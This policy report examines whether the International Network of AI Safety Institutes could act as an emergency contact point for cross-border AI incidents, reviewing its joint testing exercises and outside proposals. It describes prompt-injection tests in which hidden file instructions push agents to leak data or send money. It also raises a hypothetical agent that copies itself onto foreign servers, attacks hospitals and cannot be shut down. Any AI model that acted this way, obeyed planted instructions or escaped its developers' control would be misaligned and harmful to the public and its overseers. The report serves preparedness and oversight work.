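# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a Home for AI Emergency Contact Points

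## The Network and what an emergency contact point does

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test and study advanced AI systems. Its members come from nine countries and the European Union. It first met in November 2024 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Here, "the Network" refers to the group under either name, and "institute" refers to any member body, whatever its title.

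The Network's members compare methods for testing AI models. The Network was not set up to handle emergencies, but its staff are among the few government employees who know at first hand how these models behave. So could each country's institute be the office that other governments call in an AI emergency? An AI emergency here means an event involving an AI system that may cause severe harm across borders within hours or days, and that governments have to deal with together. Governments have agreed by treaty whom to notify of a nuclear accident, but no comparable treaty covers AI.

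In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and for UN members to consider a new international body for the most capable models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore signed the call, but the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, which also belong to the Network, did not. The EU stressed "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness" in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement its diplomatic service published.

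### From Seoul to San Francisco

The plan for a network became official on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy did not become founding members, and in September the American government confirmed Kenya as the last member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS.

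The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's launch in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list had not changed by July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

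The members' joint *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. For research, the members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. For testing, they plan to build common best practice, possibly through joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods and results. Guidance covers shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test. For inclusion, they plan to share information and tools with countries in every region. The statement qualifies each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

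### What the members have committed themselves to

The Network legally commits its members to very little. The Seoul signatories "affirm", "commend" and "intend", and their list of possible joint steps opens with "may include". The mission statement relies on "we plan". Neither text obliges a member to tell another member anything, and neither contains the usual provisions of a treaty, such as ratification or a procedure for disputes.

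National leaders backed the Seoul text, while the mission statement came from the institutes themselves, which describe their bodies as "technical organisations" working "in line with our mandates". The director of a testing institute can promise to compare benchmarks, but a promise that the state will answer an urgent call at any hour would normally have to come from someone more senior in government.

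Neither text provides for a secretariat. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was the first chair, and the members still had to discuss governance, structure and meeting frequency, according to the launch fact sheet from the American standards agency NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024). Just before the launch, CSIS described the default as flat leadership, with decisions made by consensus or by opting in. The United Kingdom has been Network Coordinator since December 2025, as its government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. This role is the closest thing to a secretariat, but its announced purpose is to help shape how members measure AI.

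The texts do not provide for a common budget either. The more than $11 million announced at the launch consisted of separate pledges by governments and foundations for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud or abuse. The largest pledge was South Korea's, at $7.2 million over four years.

The two founding texts differ on incidents. The Seoul Statement says the signatories' steps "may include" "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". A British government press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, changed "may include" to "will include". The mission statement, issued six months later, doesn't mention incidents, and neither text uses the word "emergency". Supporters of an emergency role can argue that the intention to monitor incidents survives, because the members affirmed the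 Seoul Statement when they launched the Network. But this is weak support for such a role, since a body can monitor incidents by counting them once a quarter, without ever taking a call about one.

An advantage of this loose structure is that the members have no treaty to amend, so they could agree on a list of emergency telephone numbers at their next meeting if their governments allowed it.

The ten offices would be very different, though. In late 2024 CSIS found that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts, and annual budgets of around $10 million. AISI was the outlier, with roughly £50 million. Some institutes were part of ministries or standards agencies, while South Korea's belonged to an electronics research institute and Singapore's to a university centre. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would found an institute. Only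 the EU's representative, its AI Office, had regulatory powers.

### Four tasks that "emergency role" can mean

A contact point is a named office that other governments can reach at any hour and that can verify, pass on and answer an alert. An alert is an urgent message from one government to others about a current or imminent AI emergency. There are four separate tasks connected with the office.

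Receiving an alert requires a telephone or secure line, someone awake to answer it, and a way to check who is calling. A duty officer with no knowledge of AI can do this by following a script.

Triage is the quick technical judgement of whether an alert is real, how severe it is and who must act. Written rules help with this judgement. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident must go from national to international level. Three kinds of event are escalated immediately, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model; and loss of control, in which a system acts outside its developer's control and cannot readily be stopped. For all other events, the assessor works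 through questions about severity, spread across borders, irreversibility and near misses.

The researchers then ran ten cases through the scheme. It rated five as needing international coordination, two as worth sharing information about, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, as needing no international response. A case of an autonomous agent, which they had classified as loss of control, reached only the middle grade. Gomez and colleagues conclude that such criteria depend on the underlying data and definitions. This is one reason to staff a contact point with people who can question a developer about what its model did.

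Passing on an alert involves deciding who may receive which information and then sending it. This raises legal questions and also takes courage, because the sender will rarely be certain.

Ordering a response, such as disconnecting servers, withdrawing a model or closing a network, requires legal power that most institutes lack by design. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (The Future Society, 2026), which followed a closed session of 36 experts in London in December 2025, describes a gap between institutes that have the technical expertise but cannot enforce anything and regulators that can enforce but lack the expertise. Companies voluntarily let institutes test unreleased models, and might stop if the institutes could also punish them. The Future Society therefore recommends keeping the roles separate, with formal links between them.

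Separating these roles changes how much weight an objection carries. The institutes cannot order a company to do anything, which rules them out as emergency commanders but matters little if they serve as contact points. An office that closes at six can still do research, but it is unsuitable for receiving emergency alerts.

### Alerts and incident reports

Governments already receive messages about AI incidents, but most are incident reports, which are formal accounts that a company gives to an authority, often days later and under a legal duty. California has the clearest example. Since 1 January 2026, large developers there have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state (CalMatters, 2025). The statute, as printed by Counsel Stack, allows them 15 days from discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate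 authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The state's emergency office takes the ordinary reports through a web portal, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

Incident reports and emergency alerts differ in more than speed. Gomez and colleagues point out that most reporting duties in California's law and in the EU's AI Act begin only once harm has occurred. By their reading, a California developer whose model weights are stolen has a reportable incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. They find one exception, for a model that deceives its own developer in order to subvert controls. An alert has to come earlier, because it is useful in the hours before the harm. A company also reports to its own authority, so that somebody can establish what happened and who was responsible. A government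 alerts other governments so that they can act, and has to accept that parts of the message will turn out to be wrong.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same distinction for a single national project. Scheduled reports on a model's capabilities can go to the relevant teams through ordinary channels, but the discovery of an unexpected dangerous capability may need a special one. The paper proposes basing this channel on CRITIC, the American system for the most urgent intelligence messages, which automatically take precedence over all other cables.

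### One alert, ten capitals

A hypothetical case illustrates the sequence. At ten o'clock on a Friday night in December, engineers at an AI company in San Francisco find that one of their agents, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, has copied itself onto rented servers in two foreign countries and is breaking into hospital networks from there. They cannot shut it down.

First, someone at the company has to decide to tell a government. Companies differ in what they have promised to report. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, only a commitment that the company would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model reached a capability level that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Suppose the company in this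 scenario is willing to report and has the right number. It calls the American contact point, where it is 1 a.m. on Saturday.

The duty officer checks that the caller is genuine, takes down the facts and wakes a technical team. The team asks for logs, confirms that the copies exist and estimates how fast they are spreading. It also identifies who must act, in this case whoever can cut off the servers and whoever defends the hospitals.

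The next problem is permission to share the logs. They show how the agent got out, so they also reveal a weakness in the company's security. The company's lawyers will want that detail withheld, and an intelligence agency may too. The duty officer needs standing authority to send a shorter version immediately, even on a weekend.

The alert goes to the nine other members. It is Saturday for all of them: 1 a.m. in Ottawa, 6 a.m. in London, 7 a.m. in Paris and Brussels, 9 a.m. in Nairobi, 2 p.m. in Singapore, 3 p.m. in Seoul and Tokyo, and 5 p.m. in Canberra. In each place, someone has to confirm that the message is authentic, judge it credible enough to disturb a minister or a cybersecurity agency, and find an official who can legally order a server disconnected. Members also have to send answers back, because officials in the countries where the servers are located may soon know more about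 the attack than officials in Washington do.

### Six tests

The chain can break at six points, and each of them gives a test for any office that might take on the work.

1. It must be reachable at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so one permanently staffed desk takes more than four full-time people before anyone falls ill or goes on holiday. For an institute of 25 that is about a sixth of the staff. An on-call rota is far cheaper, but only if somebody has tried the number at night. The Future Society warns that many organisations have incident response plans they have never tested.

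2. It must be able to judge the technical content, or have people on call who can. An office that merely forwards what a developer tells it adds delay, and it will forward the false alarms as well.

3. It must be allowed to share what it knows. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the information held by the two leading institutes by how safely they could give it to the Network. Shared definitions of an "AI incident" went into the easy category. Reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies went into the most guarded one, because a leak could help thieves steal a model and because companies might stop confiding in an institute that talks too freely. Thurnherr thought the Network, as it stood in early 2025, a poor forum for such reports, though less detailed versions might pass and trusted allies might exchange more in private. An alert would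 often have to be one of those thinner versions.

4. It needs a working connection to those who can act. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours at most and have that agency coordinate emergency containment. Where the contact point is a separate office, it has to know whom to wake, and that person has to take the call.

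5. The recipients must trust it. They need to know that a message is authentic, and also that the sender has no other purpose in raising the alarm, for instance against a foreign company's product. Politics comes in here. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the Network's discussions went on. Every government does as much in an international forum, but an alert has to be believable to people who remember those discussions.

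6. The system must be present where emergencies are likely to begin, which means above all in the countries whose companies build the most capable models. The United States belongs to the Network and China does not. TIME called China's absence notable in its account of the San Francisco launch, and reported that on the opening day the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1, then that company's reasoning model. An emergency that started in a Chinese laboratory would reach the ten members only through some other channel, or through its effects.

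## What the institutes have done together since 2024

The Network's joint work is evidence of how well its members could handle an alert, especially on technical judgement and trust, two of the six tests. By July 2025 the members had completed three joint testing exercises, and some pairs of institutes have tested models on their own. In 2026 the members agreed their first common guidance on testing.

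### The pilot with three institutes

In October and November 2024, just before the San Francisco launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They wanted to see how three government teams would go about testing the same model, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They used three benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions: one on school mathematics, one on reading comprehension that included questions with no answer, and one covering fourteen languages. Models already scored very high on the mathematics and reading questions, so the institutes did not expect to learn much about Llama.

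The British, American and Singaporean teams' mathematics scores at first differed by more than five percentage points, although all three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their experts met weekly, exchanged code and output logs, and found two causes. The teams' software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

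The institutes' reading comprehension scores for Llama still differed. The British team measured 73.3 out of 100, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7, largely because the Americans had spent more time improving their prompts. Only the American institute ran the multilingual questions, on which Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

In an emergency, gaps like these could look like a disagreement about how dangerous a model is, when they actually come from a setting nobody thought to mention. The three institutes now know this can happen and how to resolve it, but learning this took them several weeks, using a model they could all download and with nobody waiting for the answer.

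### Ten languages and a hacking test

The members presented a larger exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led its multilingual part, and the United Kingdom led its cybersecurity part (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

The multilingual team tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages with its own software, Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different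 computing set-up changed the results. Another model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language then checked the grades.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participating members, every member of the network except the United States. Of the two models tested, one gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The grading model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, most often because it had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

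The teams had few human graders for most languages and based their results on a single run. Differences in national law also complicated the grading. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, applied Canadian law and found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Members who receive the same alert will have a similar problem, because what the model did may be a crime in one country and legal in another.

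For the cybersecurity part, AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and the United States, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission helped with the analysis. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and all read the results in Inspect, a British software tool. The review went faster than in the pilot, which is the best evidence so far that the members work together faster with practice.

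### Testing agents

The third exercise, on agents, was the largest. Members published the first results in July 2025, when their directors met in Vancouver. The full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. The same nine members took part. The United States was not among them, but the cybersecurity team used the American institute's version of Cybench.

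Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two agents, one based on a large closed model and one on a small open model, with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user made an innocent request, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. Both figures are well below those of the multilingual exercise, though Seah and colleagues warn that the models and tasks were different.

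Translation was harder than before because the teams had to translate parts of the software tools as well as the prompts. If they translated a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. Some agents also identified their environment as a simulation. Depending on the language, one of the two grading models gave different grades from the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other did so in 23% to 41%.

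The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that AISI led the cybersecurity part and ran it with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. Each institute varied different settings, such as the randomness of the model's output or the amount of text it could produce. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting did, and doubling the text allowance made almost no difference.

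Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong file name. The report is also inconsistent about which model gets worse as randomness increases. It is Model E in the analysis but Model F in the summary of findings. This small mistake was still there six months after the first results came out, and people working through the night would probably make more.

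### Work in pairs

Some of the closest cooperation has involved only two members. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the American and British institutes had jointly tested a model from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. In July 2026 the Canadian and Korean institutes signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, according to *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026).

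South Korea and Singapore went further and ran the same tests separately to find out whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office and customer service work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research had studied this risk less than deliberate attacks. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models, for a total of 660 runs between them.

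The Singaporean and South Korean institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores were far apart. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model completed the task both correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in how they set up the exercise and the software around the models. They could therefore jointly advise a minister on which model was safest but not on how often it worked safely, and triage requires both.

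### A new name and a narrower focus

According to the head of the Korean institute in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the members agreed at the Vancouver meeting in July 2025 that their governments' diverging approaches to AI should not stop the joint research. The Korean official said they also discussed renaming the Network, since the British and American institutes had already changed their names, but some members objected. The official added that the United Kingdom would take over the leadership from the United States after November. The Australian Department of Industry's (2025) list of participants does not include Kenya.

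The objections did not last. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in early December, alongside a major AI research conference. The members adopted the present name, which omits the word "safety", and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. According to Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, the head of the Korean institute said the Network needed to realign its priorities because AI had changed so quickly, and confirmed that the United Kingdom had led the calls for a new name. The change also suited the political shift in London and Washington.

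The members can still take on emergency work under the new name, but such work is harder to propose because they have just agreed to concentrate on something else. They also have different reasons for taking part. British ministers describe the Network as a way to build public trust in AI, while NIST wants CAISI's participation to support practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Given that aim, a warning about a Chinese model would be more convincing coming from several members together than from CAISI alone.

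The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should have a clear objective, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and choose settings that suit the test's purpose. Evaluators should also check the quality of their work, report each evaluation separately and state how uncertain the results are. They should consider different languages and cultures, and write their main findings so that policymakers can understand them.

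The members left five questions open, including what evaluators should share about their methods when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Fifteen months after the launch, they had not agreed on an answer to that question even for planned research, and a contact point would have to decide it early in an emergency.

By the time the institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society groups present, individual institutes had published papers on some of these questions. UK AISI summarises these papers. The Canadian institute argued for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive material such as datasets on biological weapons or working jailbreaks. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform, then run light tests, and test further only if those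 find something. This is close to triage, although the institute was addressing small budgets rather than short deadlines.

### The first best-practice guidance

The members also completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in time for the Seoul meeting. NAAIMES is the abbreviation of the Network's new name. The document covers tests that software can grade without a person judging each answer, and is meant for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build.

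The guidance covers the steps of an evaluation in order: deciding what to measure, choosing an existing benchmark, setting up the test, running it and looking for errors. Evaluators should explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70% to 80% of the rest, and keep the remainder unseen for the final score. They should also start with small runs to catch faults early, and read transcripts for signs that the model has cheated, for instance by finding the answers online, or has noticed that it is being tested.

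The guidance does not cover incidents, alerts or contact points. It also leaves out several kinds of testing that an emergency would call for: tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It does not cover how to interpret results either. A duty team dealing with an agent that had copied itself onto foreign servers would find little in it about what the agent might do next.

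The guidance on record-keeping would still be useful in an emergency. It tells evaluators to keep complete logs of a model's inputs and outputs, along with its version, provider and all settings. If a company or an institute had kept such records beforehand, colleagues in another country could start reading them immediately instead of first working out what they were looking at. The members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

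### How the ten members compare

The members' technical experience varies widely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the published record of all ten members in the three joint testing exercises. It distinguishes between deciding what a test covers and controlling the computers, data and model access needed to run it. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from grading answers to writing its own tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

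The table combines the exercise reports with CSIS's findings from late 2024. These sources are incomplete, so "not stated" means only that they do not give the information.

| Member | Budget or host body | Part in the joint tests | Regulatory powers (2024) | Tests of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Budget not stated; four outside organisations supplied technical work in 2025 | Repeated the Mandarin tests; ran cybersecurity tests on agents | None | Not stated |
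| Canada | Not stated | Translated and graded; analysed cybersecurity results | None | Not stated |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Ran cybersecurity tests on agents | Yes | Not stated |
| France | Not stated | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; ran agent tests on a model it hosted itself | None | Not stated |
| Japan | Not stated | Co-led the multilingual tests and repeated those in Japanese | None | Not stated |
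| Kenya | Not stated | Translated and graded; wrote ten fraud tasks; no record of running a model | None | Not stated |
| Singapore | University centre | Co-led all three exercises; ran most of the language tests | None | Not stated |
| South Korea | Electronics research institute | Ran agent tests with different models and settings; ran half of the test with Singapore | None | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | About £50 million a year (2024) | Co-led the pilot; led both cybersecurity parts | None | Anthropic model, with the United States (2024) |
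| United States | Standards agency NIST | Co-led the pilot; helped analyse cybersecurity results in early 2025; absent from the agent exercise | None | Anthropic model, with the United Kingdom (2024) |

The record of who did which work doesn't show who else could have done it. Adan and colleagues note that Kenya's staff might have been able to run the tests if the exercise had given them the chance. Australia has the technical skill, but some of it came from a national research agency, a university institute and two other organisations, so Australia would need an arrangement for calling their staff at night.

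An institute with little testing experience would depend on a colleague abroad for triage, most likely one in London, Singapore or Washington. A country is less likely to accept a request to disconnect its servers if it has to take another government's word for the reason.

### From planned tests to urgent calls

The strongest argument for using the Network in an emergency is that many of its staff already know each other, and governments cannot create that familiarity during a crisis. The multilingual report credits 46 people, and 33 of them also appear in the report on agents. The Korean and Singaporean study has eight authors, seven of whom had also worked on the agent exercise. They have argued about what counts as harmful, read the same transcripts and traced errors in one another's results. An engineer in Seoul who receives a worrying log from Singapore will probably know who produced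 it and with which software.

But the exercises lacked most of the difficulties of an emergency. The members chose the models and agreed the tasks in advance. They mostly used models that anyone could download, so no company had to give them access or release confidential logs. From the agent exercise onwards they also replaced the models' names with letters, whereas an alert has to name the system. And in Paris they said their results should not be read as a judgement on whether a model was unsafe, though that is what a government would be calling about.

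Most of the participants are researchers, so knowing each other would help with triage but not with reaching the officials who can act. None of the published accounts of these exercises and meetings mentions an emergency drill, or even a check on whether members can reach each other outside office hours. A basic drill would take far less work than translating more than a thousand agent tasks. The coordinator could send the other nine members a fictional alert late on a Friday and record how long each takes to reply.

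## Proposals to give the Network an emergency role

Researchers outside government suggested an emergency role for the Network before its members had met. They and later writers disagree about who should fill that role. Some name the Network, others want a new international body, and several leave the question open.

### Proposals from before the launch

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, raised the idea in *Safer together*, an article for the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It suggested that the Network's members could respond quickly and jointly to AI failures or breaches if they set up protocols for data-sharing, joint evaluations and emergency communication. *Safer together* does not explain who would answer a call or what they would do next. It also suggests that institutes could specialise, some in incident response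 and others in testing. One well-equipped institute might then answer night-time calls for several countries. But The Future Society also warned that specialisation could leave members cut off, after a diplomatic quarrel, from a partner they relied on for critical work.

The article also compares three kinds of secretariat: one that rotates among the members, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN or the OECD. The Future Society was thinking of routine coordination, but the drawbacks it lists would matter more in an emergency. A rotating secretariat loses institutional memory at each handover. Members may suspect a permanent host country of favouring its own priorities, and the procedures of an intergovernmental organisation could delay a response.

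Two think tanks advised the Network at about the same time, but neither proposed an emergency role. CSIS thought the members had too few resources to cooperate on everything. It advised them to do a few specific projects well, starting with a research agenda and then a common approach to testing, and to meet about every six months.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommended work on standards, information sharing and evaluations because these topics were urgent, suited the institutes' skills and gained from cooperation. The closest they came to proposing emergency work was to suggest that members develop secure protocols for exchanging information, and perhaps later a central clearing house. They also described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right. If that is right, the Network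 itself cannot take on a duty to answer calls, and each member would have to accept that duty separately.

The most ambitious plan of 2024 came from the third International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), a meeting of scientists in Venice that September. Participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and two professors from Tsinghua University, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The meeting's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on every state to develop an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents at home. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. They would also commit, under "emergency preparedness agreements", to registering advanced models, reporting incidents and setting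 tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance.

The Venice group praised the existing institutes and asked states to fund them properly, but it wanted a new international body to bring the national authorities together. In time, countries could enforce that body's standards with penalties, such as closing their markets to violators. Most of the Network's members are not regulators, so it could not take on this role without becoming a very different organisation.

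### Later proposals and their hosts

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study published by the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for deciding when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which makes early warning valuable. They asked developers, institutes and government departments to improve international coordination, but this recommendation does not specify who should host that coordination. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had examined the same kind of threat only from the perspective of the US federal government.

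After its closed session in London in December 2025, The Future Society again proposed a role for the Network, this time with two specific tasks. The Network should work with standards bodies on incident reporting standards that are compatible across countries. It should also help the institutes agree on common protocols for sharing information, so that they can detect, contain and recover from cross-border incidents while each keeps its operational independence. The Future Society recommends secure channels for incidents that affect several countries separately, and addresses that recommendation to international institutions in general, so another organisation might run them. These ideas won notable support at the session, but the participants did not reach a consensus.

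Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has made the most direct case for giving the Network an emergency role. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect governments to agree on serious AI rules only after a crisis, and want them to prepare now. They recommend that governments give the institutes formal, funded duties in a crisis and place institute staff close to political decision-makers. They also propose rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, similar to the teams that respond to disease outbreaks and cyberattacks. The teams would diagnose a threat, help stop it from getting worse and, ideally, coordinate the international response. Wilkinson and colleagues consider the Network "likely the most viable future institutional 'home'" for these teams.

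Wilkinson and colleagues suggest starting with countries that already trust each other, by building on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Kenya and South Korea, two of the Network's ten members, belong to none of these groups and could be left out at the start. Alongside the experts' network, Wilkinson and colleagues want separate back-channels between political decision-makers, comparable to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

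Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes firmer obligations. It responds to events that began in December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, started producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, France widened one and India demanded compliance reports, but each country acted alone. The article proposes a standing "Rapid Response Network" of institutes, which would have to send each other their data on any cross-border harm within 24 to 48 hours. Separate notification agreements would oblige governments to respond as far as their domestic powers allow. The proposed group includes two countries outside the existing Network, India and China, and its list of institutes omits four Network members, Australia,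 France, Kenya and South Korea.

Grok is an awkward example for this proposal. Governments knew about the images within days without any alert, but they lacked the power to stop the chatbot outside their own territory, and a faster message would not have given them that power. A 48-hour limit would also be far too long for an emergency that develops within hours.

Some people still prefer a new body. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, speakers at a panel discussion proposed an international incident-response centre.

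| Source | Host | Emergency task |
|---|---|---|
| *Safer together* (2024) | The Network | Protocols for data-sharing and emergency communication |
| CSIS (2024) | None | None proposed |
| Adan and colleagues (2024) | None | None proposed; secure information-sharing protocols for the Network |
| IDAIS (2024) | A new international body | Incident reporting, tripwires and a global contingency plan |
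| Somani and colleagues (2025) | Left open | Better international coordination on loss of control |
| The Future Society (2026) | The Network for protocols; international institutions for secure channels | Common rules for reporting and responding to incidents |
| Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) | The Network, starting with allies | Rapid-response teams of experts |
| Just Security (2026) | The institutes, with China and India | Exchange of incident data within 24 to 48 hours |
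| Digital Watch | A new centre | Incident response |

Some tasks in the table involve incident reports, which an institute could handle during office hours. Others involve what the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls incident response, in which information flows in several directions in real time. Incident response needs a contact point, but none of the proposals that name the Network specifies who would answer a call at night.

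### What the institutes could tell each other

All these proposals depend on what the institutes may share. Thurnherr sorted the information AISI and CAISI hold by whether it includes sensitive company property and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information with the Network. This covers software for testing, standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons from setting up an institute. If either answer is yes, the institute should withhold the information for now. This covers reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, access to unreleased models, results of tests on them, and company secrets such as model weights.

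The institute decides case by case when the answers are unclear, as with early research findings, forecasts, risk estimates, detailed testing methods and the results of tests on models already on the market. It treats results from tests done before a model's release the same way once the company has released the model.

In a hypothetical case, a company in London has given AISI early access to an unreleased model, which gave beginners accurate help with growing a dangerous virus in AISI's tests. A week later, the company discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights onto rented servers in another Network country. AISI's staff draft an alert and check each part of it against Thurnherr's categories.

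| Part of the draft alert | Default under Thurnherr's framework | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, using a definition the members share | Share | None, if they have agreed a definition |
| The model's name, design and weights | Withhold | Company secrets |
| Results of the virus tests | Withhold until release | Company secrets and hazardous detail |
| Prompts that produced the dangerous help | Decide case by case | Hazardous detail |
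| How the intruders got in | Withhold | Company secrets; others could use the same weakness |
| What the thieves could do next | Decide case by case | Might encourage others to seek the model |
| Whom the intelligence services suspect | Not a listed category; withhold if a leak would endanger security | Classified material |
| Location of the servers | Not a listed category | Might reveal how investigators found them |

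If AISI followed the defaults strictly, the alert would contain little more than a severity grade. Officials in the other country would have to decide whether to disconnect a hosting company's servers without knowing which model was on them or why it was dangerous.

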